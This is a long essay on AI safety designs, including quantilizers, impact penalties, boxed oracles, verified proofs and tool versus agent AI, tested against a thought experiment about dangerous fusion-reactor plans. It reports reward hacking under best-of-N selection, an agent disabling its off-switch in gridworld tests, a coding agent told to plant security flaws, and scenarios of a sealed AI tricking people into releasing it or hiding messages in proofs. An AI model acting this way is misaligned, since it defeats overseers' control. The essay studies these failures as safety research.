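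In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. With 10 nats, this happened some of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from that of real teachers than from the model's imitation of them. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

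A silent teacher is harmless, and the paper says that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. But this failure affects how to read the fusion bound, because h is the share of disastrous designs in the model's distribution. That share could be much higher than the share among real engineers' designs, especially for a kind of machine that no engineer has built.

The paper's remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It considers every explanation of the human's behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the explanations differ, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. In theory this restores the guarantee, but nobody has a practical way to build it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit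 what a superhuman system achieves, and they hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

### Tests of harder and softer selection

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car had to reach a finish line but earned points for moving right, a hopping robot had to travel forwards but earned points for leaning, and a pinball player could collect many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximized the score exploited it in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizers on all three tasks.

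The results were less impressive when compared with plain imitation. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) clearly beat the imitator on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators on the car and pinball tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of human play to learn from and copied it imperfectly.

Language model developers already use best-of-N, a method closely related to quantilizing. One model writes N answers, and a second model scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. If an answer has probability h of appearing in a single draw, its probability of appearing among N draws is at most N × h, so N plays the same role here as 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection gets stronger, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls.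 The paper proves that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods and offers a procedure for finding where to stop. In its experiments, weaker selection reduced the problem with little extra computation.

Other results are less encouraging. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), penalizing drift in best-of-N brings little improvement, probably because best-of-N already stays close to the original model unless N grows exponentially. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that choose among 75 candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic. The researchers then tested random selection weighted towards high scores, at four levels of strictness, over 60 cases with ten repetitions each. No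 level was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error, and the researchers call the method a modest mitigation.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model the same rise and fall mathematically. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in this model, because a system needs competence to do great damage. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that however little information the designers supply, there is some score and some level of optimization at which the system does better than it would by acting without any information. The theorem doesn't show how designers could find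 that level or whether the improvement would be large enough to matter. For the fusion user, it could be as small as a slightly better heater.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues expect that making an agent optimize less would significantly reduce its performance, because it restricts planning on every task, dangerous or not. They don't expect the safety benefit to be worth that loss. They see more promise in myopic training, in which developers never adjust a system in response to results beyond a limited time horizon, so training doesn't reward long-term schemes. That would help against a system with long-term goals of its own, but GPT-N had no such goals, and the harm came from what people later did with its honest answer.

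### Attainable utility preservation

An impact penalty limits the results of a system's search, not the search itself. It reduces the system's reward when the system changes the world more than inaction would. Change is hard to measure, because the measure has to distinguish trivial changes, such as moving a grain of sand, from serious ones, such as poisoning a river. A list of forbidden effects would omit any that its writer forgot.

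Alex Turner worked on a measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that large mistakes tend to interfere with many goals at once. Broken machinery, for example, is bad for anyone who needs it, whatever they want to make. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if its designers gave it the wrong one.

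The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. Let Vᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these amounts:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s, ∅)|.

To keep the units from mattering, the method divides this by a scale, usually the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing, Σ Vᵢ(s, ∅). The agent then maximizes

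R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that escapes being switched off gains the ability to pursue nearly every goal, and the designers want to discourage that as much as they want to discourage breaking things.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability, an earlier penalty that Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors developed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a situation is by how many steps the agent needs to get there. The version Turner and colleagues tested penalized only losses of reachability, measured against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. They ran the tests in five gridworlds, small grids of squares where an agent moves one square at a time.

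| Gridworld | What the agent should not do | Agent with no penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disable its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Rescue a vase, then put it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
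| Interference | Stop a pallet that is already on its way to someone | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In the vase test, the agent earned its reward for rescuing the vase from a conveyor belt, then failed by putting it back. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, and the agent returned it to the belt to restore that outcome and avoid further penalties. AUP prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same improvements.

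The auxiliary goals were generated at random, so none had any connection with crates or vases, yet just five were enough to prevent side effects. This surprisingly small number supports the idea that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes along with the ability to pursue others. The experiments also show that an agent can be too cautious, since it never finishes the task when λ is greater than 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and leaves nothing attainable, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the agent receives 1 − λ, which is then negative.

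The version that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A simpler version, which measured only the immediate change, failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch made little difference until one step later, when the shutdown would have happened.

### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah doubts that AUP or any other impact penalty can be both objective (independent of what people value) and safe (able to rule out every catastrophic plan) while still letting the system do useful work. He has argued for this view, but said that he hadn't proved it and didn't expect everyone to accept it.

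Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People could have cared so much about remaining the best at games that its victory would have been a catastrophe. A penalty that takes no account of human values has to treat that imaginary world and the real one alike. It must either forbid AlphaGo in both, which makes the system useless in the real world, or allow it in both, which makes the system unsafe in the imaginary one. It is easy to achieve any two of safety, usefulness and independence from human values. For example, if a task is worth at most 1 point, a flat penalty of 1.01 for doing anything is perfectly safe and takes no account of human values, but the system will never do anything.

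Turner replied that AUP takes some account of human values even though no one specifies them. People are more likely to switch off an agent when they disapprove of what it does, and being switched off changes what the agent can attain, so the penalty discourages actions that people dislike. Shah answered that the more AUP depends on this effect, the less objective it is. Turner's argument also holds only if people notice what they would disapprove of in time to intervene.

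Krakovna has come to hold much the same view as Shah. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, the host, Daniel Filan, asked what distinguishes deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city from other effects on the weather, except that people care about it so much more. Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to construct a measure that is both useful and independent of human values.

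Some supporters make more modest claims for impact penalties. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that the penalties were never meant to be a complete solution. One use it suggests is to keep small errors in a roughly correct goal from leading to extreme actions. Arbital treats low impact as partly a limitation and partly a kind of alignment, because a system with a successful penalty would not want to carry out large plans. Turner's *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* lists his own doubts, including that low-impact agents may be much harder to put to use and that competition will probably tempt developers to skip any safety measure that adds time or computing costs.

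If Shah is right, designers have to put some human values into the penalty, as researchers have done when testing the idea on language models.

### Impact penalties on language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with a panel of weaker AI models that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. The caution setting, λ, automatically rises after each harmful outcome and falls after each harmless one, so the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the operator chooses.

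In one experiment, a coding agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems, and the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution half the time. Always choosing the thorough solution solved 29% of the problems and let a flaw through in 55% of cases. Always choosing the minimal solution solved 12% and let through none. Using the penalty with a 5% target for flaws kept the flaw rate very close to the target but solved only 14.3% of the problems, losing most of the benefit of the better solutions. Even with flaws in 21% of cases, it solved only 19.7%.

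The penalty reduced performance less in a text adventure game with moral choices. At the loosest setting, it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without any penalty, probably because players in this game can often do well while behaving decently. Performance fell more in the coding test because the researchers had deliberately put the flaws into the best work. How much a penalty reduces usefulness therefore depends a good deal on how closely harmful and useful options are linked, and in the fusion story they are linked about as closely as they can be.

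*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do one another favours at work. Some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalizing harm to that team cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The researchers then told agents which of their earlier changes had broken somebody else's work. With this feedback, agents could keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do so, which suggests that part of the drop in favours comes from agents not knowing what they have damaged.

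Both experiments depend on someone seeing the harm and reporting it. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and their controller becomes more careful only after something has gone wrong. That is reasonable for software flaws that engineers can repair, but not for the release of a reactor design, which nobody can recall once it is public.

### A printed reactor design

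When GPT-N prints its plans, the immediate effect is ink on paper. The important effects come later, through the people who read the plans. An impact penalty could treat those people in two ways, and neither works well.

The penalty could count only changes in what the system itself can do, as AUP does. Printing a document hardly alters GPT-N's own abilities, so the penalty would be close to zero and GPT-N would print the plans. Turner and colleagues chose their step-by-step comparison partly to allow for other people's responses. This makes sense for a factory robot, which shouldn't counteract everything its human colleagues do, but for a system that acts only by informing people, it leaves out nearly all of the impact.

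The other possibility is to predict what readers will do and count that too. The penalty would then be enormous for any design that gave the whole world cheap power, whether or not it could become a weapon. The system would have to refuse both kinds of design unless its developers told it that electricity is welcome and bombs aren't, and the penalty would then no longer be value-neutral.

This broader penalty might still have helped Wentworth's user, who asked for a generator to power one house. The smallest change that satisfies the request is a generator that stays in one garage, so a system with accurate predictions would prefer an answer that kept the plans private. Telling the user about the bomb would be one way to do this. But a false warning that the generator leaks radiation would reduce the penalty just as much if the user believed it, and so would plans too confusing for anyone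 else to follow.

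## Limiting what a system can output, from short answers to checked proofs

GPT-N changes the world only through what people read, so its developers could restrict its answers rather than its search. They could keep the answers very short, reward the system in a way that makes readers' reactions irrelevant to it, or accept only answers that a simple program can check.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two oracles, one limited to short answers and the other indifferent to its readers. They assumed that the computer is perfectly sealed, but that the AI inside may be arbitrarily intelligent, aims to get out, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer to any question. A design that is safe under these harsh assumptions should also be safe with a weaker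 system.

### An oracle that picks from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a fixed list. People write the list in advance and include only answers they know or strongly suspect are harmless. In the most extreme version, the oracle can only answer yes or no. To allow free text, people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

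The length of an answer in bits is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single it out, so one pick from N options carries log₂ N bits. A pick from 1,024 options carries 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a small team could read all 1,024 possible answers before allowing any of them. A one-megabyte reactor specification holds 8 million bits, as much as 800,000 such picks. Nobody could examine every possible one-megabyte file, because the number of them has about 2.4 million digits.

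A long answer can still be dangerous when it is split into short messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released. A single oracle could do the same over several questions, so its only goal must be the reward for its current answer.

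This oracle could help fusion engineers choose among options they already have. They could give it 1,024 magnet layouts and ask which will hold the hot fuel longest. They could then build the chosen layout and another picked at random, and base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this kind of comparison for choosing research projects. In *Contest*, a 2019 forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong applied it to a million possible AI safety projects, a choice that takes just under 20 bits.

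The oracle can't pick a design better than the best one on the list. If engineers fill the list with ordinary proposals, and one proposal in a billion would work, a list of 1,024 has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a working design. A list of a billion would probably contain at least one, and the oracle could identify it with only 30 bits. But somebody would have to produce a billion designs and make sure that each was harmless, which would require them to anticipate dangers such as the bomb.

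Questions about magnets suit this oracle because magnets don't react to its forecasts. Share prices do react to forecasts, so an oracle that names next week's best stock may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

The fusion user needed only one bit, a yes or no on whether somebody could turn the generator into a weapon. That answer is hard to score. Specialists can confirm a "yes" by finding a way to convert the generator, but failing to find one doesn't confirm a "no". People could ask instead whether a particular team will find a conversion within a year, which has a definite answer. But a team that knows the oracle predicted success may search harder, so the prediction could help cause that success.

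### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by answering as though nobody will ever read its answer. In an "erasure", which happens with some small probability, the setup hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system stores the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer, so it can't gain any reward by manipulating readers.

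Let F be the quantity people want to know, such as a prototype's power output, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a common penalty for errors, the reward is

R = −I(F − o)².

Write p for the probability of an erasure, and m and v for the average and the variance of F when an erasure happens. The expected reward is then

−p[v + (m − o)²].

Nobody reads an erased answer, so o can't affect m or v. The oracle does best by setting o equal to m, its honest expectation. The probability p changes the size of the expected reward but not the best answer, so erasures can be rare.

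Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. In this simulation, published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company with a published forecast made 70% of the profit it would have made without one, plus 60% of the forecast. If it would have made 6 and the forecast was 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but not when they were published, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw its forecasts.

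This matters little for a prototype's power output, which doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. But engineers must be willing to run the test every time the forecast is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment works is useful only if people will test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

That condition is a problem for questions about publishing the fusion plans. To score a forecast of the consequences, people would have to publish the plans after the forecast was erased and count the damage. It would be safer to ask how likely a trusted team of specialists would be to find a way to make a weapon from the plans in a year of trying. If the forecast was erased, the team would search in private. Otherwise, the user would get a probability without waiting for the search. The system could no longer earn a reward by making a forecast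 that spurred the team on.

The counterfactual oracle has no limit on answer length, so it could produce full reactor plans by predicting what a team of engineers would design after ten years of work. Entrants in Armstrong's contest proposed similar uses, such as predicting the best future posts on a research forum or the message that people would most like to send themselves from a week ahead. The oracle's design removes the risk of deliberate manipulation, which GPT-N never attempted, but the reactor plans could still be easy to convert into a bomb.

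A participant in the contest discussion raised a stranger problem with long answers. The message from a week ahead comes from a world in which the oracle gave no answer. If a hostile AI arose in that world, it might write the message itself to influence people in this one. Oracles whose forecasts overlap in time could relay such messages from decades ahead. A commenter proposed that after an erasure, people should stop using oracles for the period the erased forecast covers. The participant agreed that this would prevent the relay, though a hostile AI could still send a message back by the length of one forecast.

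A more basic doubt is whether training would produce an oracle with the intended indifference. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but only to the degree that training makes them ignore the consequences of their predictions. The versions that researchers have some idea how to build are less safe than some that they don't know how to build. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

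### The Provability Oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes these restrictions about as far as they can go. It is an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions is obviously safe, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to go wrong. Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, and limits its answers to a few bits. She would ask it which of two policies is better for escaping the dangers of AI. Bob replies that any answer might steer the world towards a hostile AI.

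Alice settles on a machine that only tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of mathematics. It writes each proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and nobody sees the proof.

Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* says that this machine might be containable, meaning that its builders may have considered every kind of option it has. If the checker works, the machine can't get a 1 without a valid proof, so people can trust a 1 whatever the machine's aims are. They can trust a 0 less, because the machine could hold back a proof it knows. The setup discards the proof because a valid proof can include unnecessary steps, which a clever author could use to spell out a message.

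Bob agrees that the system might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely connected with prime numbers. Bob asks how knowing the answer would save the world. He says the machine would advance some fields of mathematics by decades but MIRI's own research by only a week or a month, because most of that research is thinking up the right theorems. If the machine could also suggest theorems, it would again have a rich channel of communication with its readers.

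*Relevant limited AI* likewise says that nobody had stated a plan for using this ability to avert catastrophe. Agreeing to build only Provability Oracles would not be enough, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to keep everyone to one kind of AI indefinitely. In Yudkowsky's terms, the oracle doesn't enable a pivotal act, which is a single large act that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

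But the machine is less restricted than it looks. A comment below the dialogue points out that people can recover a whole solution one digit at a time, by asking whether any solution starts with 1 and whether any starts with 0. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Somebody with a Provability Oracle could submit the statement that the number has a prime factor below some value, and then the opposite statement. One of the two always has a proof, so the verdicts would show which half of the range the smaller factor is in. For a 2,048-bit number, about a thousand such steps would find the factor. So even if the machine can't harm its owners, they could use it to harm other people, for example by breaking their encryption.

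In principle, the same method could extract the 8 million bits of a reactor specification, if somebody had a formal definition of a working reactor. There would probably be many working designs, and the machine could steer the user toward particular ones by withholding proofs for the others.

### Impressive proofs in 2026

AI systems have since produced proofs of the kind Alice wanted, and people have published them in full. Most are in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Its kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense here, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. An early large-scale example is Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to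 write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is 13 million lines long. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem on paper in 1995, in 129 pages.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some setting of a group of on-off switches satisfies a list of short conditions. The hypothesis was that in the worst case the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the number of switches. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose central algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. These results are relevant to Alice's machine because a Provability Oracle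 is essentially a good solver for puzzles like 3-SAT, as noted in another comment on the dialogue. Whether such puzzles have a truly fast solution is still an open question, so the new algorithms do not amount to that oracle.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's own example. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the code compiles, that several independent checkers accept the proof, and that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. One of the checkers checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann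 Hypothesis* (2026).

People have had much less success reading the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why, which is almost exactly what they would have learned from a Provability Oracle.

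In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no kinks in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. The leading paper reaches a counterexample by a different route, using tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. That route had no Lean proof yet, and Morrison joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it might therefore be nonsense.

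These results are impressive in Wentworth's sense, since they solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer. They also weaken the step of his argument that says people will have trouble judging solutions they can't understand, because a checker lets them judge whether a proof is correct without understanding it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) adds that this works whether or not the AI that wrote the proof is aligned.

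But these systems were general models with no limit on what they could think about. The same Claude models that prove theorems also write software and find security flaws. Checking a proof makes that proof trustworthy but leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. The published proofs also lack the Provability Oracle's narrow channel. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof hid one letter, together they could hold a one-megabyte reactor specification 17 times.

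The checkers need protection as well. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that powerful AI models led to a short spike that year in bugs found in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner hasn't seen one try this without being told to. He responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs, and it was one of the checkers the community used on the Riemann proof. The community also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Alice's machine needs a checker it can't fool, and people came much closer to having one in 2026.

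### True statements that do harm

A checker can't determine whether a true statement is safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack, which took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage costs to find, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so publishing the attack did more good than harm.

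On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

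Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The same is true of the bomb in Wentworth's story. A formal proof of such a weakness would pass a checker as easily as the Riemann proof did. Even a one-bit answer that a particular method is weak could help an attacker by showing where to look.

In this case, the people involved recognized what they had and kept the details private, like most of the inventors in Donald Hobson's example. They could also offer the public replacement standards, which already existed. No new standard could make the fusion plans harmless if they were online.

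The same ability can help defenders. In October Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude had written, in a project with the company Theorem, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes the libraries as part of Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz looks for faults by fuzzing, which means feeding programs many unusual inputs to see whether any cause a crash. A proof can cover every possible input up to a stated size, while fuzzing can only try some of them.

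EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee applies only to 239 places where test inputs enter the software, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. It does not cover software that uses the libraries in other ways.

These proofs count against Bob's claim that a machine for proving theorems would be useless. The theorem that a program never crashes is easy to think of, and a proof of it is valuable even if no person ever reads it. *Provably safe systems* proposes extending the method to much of the world's infrastructure, arguing that malicious AI systems will probably find and exploit any weakness that no proof rules out. This is at least the beginning of the kind of plan that Arbital could not find. But it would work only where someone can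 define safety in a form that a computer can check.

### What a proof could certify about a reactor

A proof about a reactor would depend on a mathematical model of the reactor and a specification, a precise statement of what the reactor must or mustn't do. People have to supply both. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus, writing for the verification company Runtime Verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things when they call a system verified.

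The reactor's control software would be the easiest part. A proof could show that, for any sensor readings within a given range, the program never crashes and never sends the magnets more current than a set limit. This is close to what Claude proved about the libraries.

A proof that the shielding keeps radiation below a legal limit would be harder to rely on. Even if the mathematics were perfect, the proof would depend on measurements of real materials, each with some error, and on the assumption that the owner built the wall as drawn. Engineers would still have to test the machine, and they would learn more from a proof that held for a wide range of errors than from one that assumed exact values.

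The fusion user needed a different theorem, that nobody can easily turn the generator into a weapon. In formal terms, it might read

for every modification m in M, yield(m) < L,

where M is the set of changes that somebody might make to the machine, yield(m) is the energy of the largest explosion the changed machine could produce, and L is a limit that everyone accepts as harmless. Somebody has to define M. If it includes only the changes that its author thought of, the proof has the same blind spots as the author. If it includes everything that a person could build with the generator's parts and any others on sale, the theorem may be false for nearly every machine. A good definition would require a weapons specialist, and the definition might itself be too dangerous to publish.

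Failed attempts at such a proof could be dangerous too. While working on the library proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Similarly, a system that tried and failed to prove that nobody could convert a reactor might discover how to convert it. This gives the Provability Oracle a use that Alice and Bob didn't consider. It could attempt the proof, discard all its work, and show people only the verdict.

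Wentworth's generator is easy to convert into a weapon, so with a sound model and a good definition of M, the theorem would be false and the verdict would be 0. Many harmless reactors would also get a 0, because the system failed to find a proof or the model was too crude to support one. People who published plans only after a 1 would therefore lose some good designs, but they would be protected against every conversion that M covers, even if the machine were hostile. They would also have to include weapons in the specification before they knew of any danger. A regulator could do this once, with specialist help, and apply the same specification to every reactor submitted.

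## AI without goals of its own: tools, services and predictors

A checked proof is trustworthy even if a hostile machine wrote it, but people can state few questions about a reactor in a form that a program can check. For the rest, they have to rely on the system's answers without proof. Some researchers therefore want to build systems with no goals of their own, which would have no reason to deceive anyone.

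Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the best-known case for AI without goals of its own. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and wrote the piece to explain why GiveWell didn't recommend the institute, later renamed MIRI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI the right goals. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI would be more than 90% likely to end badly, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked its goals and found no fault. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

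Karnofsky preferred something like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He described tools and agents as two programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action. A tool instead prints a summary of the calculation, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects, and some alternatives. The tool's program has no instruction to increase the quantity in the real world, so it has no incentive to mislead its reader.

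This argument covers only trickery. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. In his reply to Wentworth, Rohin Shah also defended tool AI only on the ground that it doesn't trick its users, and GPT-N meets that standard. But Karnofsky also expected tools to be far safer than agents overall, and in the fusion story they may not be, because a convertible design does much the same damage once the plans are public, whether a tool or an agent found it.

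Karnofsky's tool comes closer than GPT-N to giving a warning, because its summary covers the likely results of an action. But a fusion generator has countless results, from lower electricity bills to waste heat. A readable summary has to leave out nearly all of them, so a person or some part of the program has to decide which ones matter.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky later in 2012 and thought that this reporting step hid much of the difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could report that a player had to move a pawn or lose the game, but the true explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers can ask for explanations that people understand, but the system then needs a model of its reader and some score for the reader's state of mind, and it will search for whatever text raises that score.

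In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does, and the patient gives up and dies. The forecast was accurate, and it also scores as a cure because the disease is gone at no cost.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a very capable planner could be as simple as a route finder. Researchers needed about 30 years to find a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A system that could outdo them would have to do original research and write new programs, and its makers would find it much harder to understand what it was doing.

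The disease example depends on scoring an answer by what happens after somebody reads it. Designers can avoid that mistake, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did with their counterfactual oracle. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, though, because he wasn't claiming that tools are worse than agents. He thought that "just make suggestions" was an English phrase that still had to be turned into a design, and that building a safe tool would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent.

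A tool AI's best suggestion would sometimes be to let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a request for the best plan that fits within the owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than any person at carrying out the plan. A user who asked for the cheapest way to get a working generator might therefore receive a plan that starts with giving the AI a bank account and an email address. Even if that user refused, a competitor might accept such a plan.

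### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win out over tools. Gwern observes that people would rather be driven to their destination than get good driving directions.

Keeping a person in charge of every action also limits speed. If human review takes a fraction h of a job's total time, no improvement in the AI can make the job run more than 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trader's decisions, so the trader can never run more than twice as fast. People also stop being useful as reviewers. In chess matches between human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes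 by clicking on the wrong square.

This part of the argument is much stronger for trading than for reactors. If a reactor takes a year to build and test, a week spent reviewing the plans adds about 2% to the schedule, and few buyers would skip the review to save that week.

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that adapts as results come in can often use only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. A neural network can likewise choose which examples to train on, how much computation to use on each, and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can at least match a tool, and it can do better whenever actions help.

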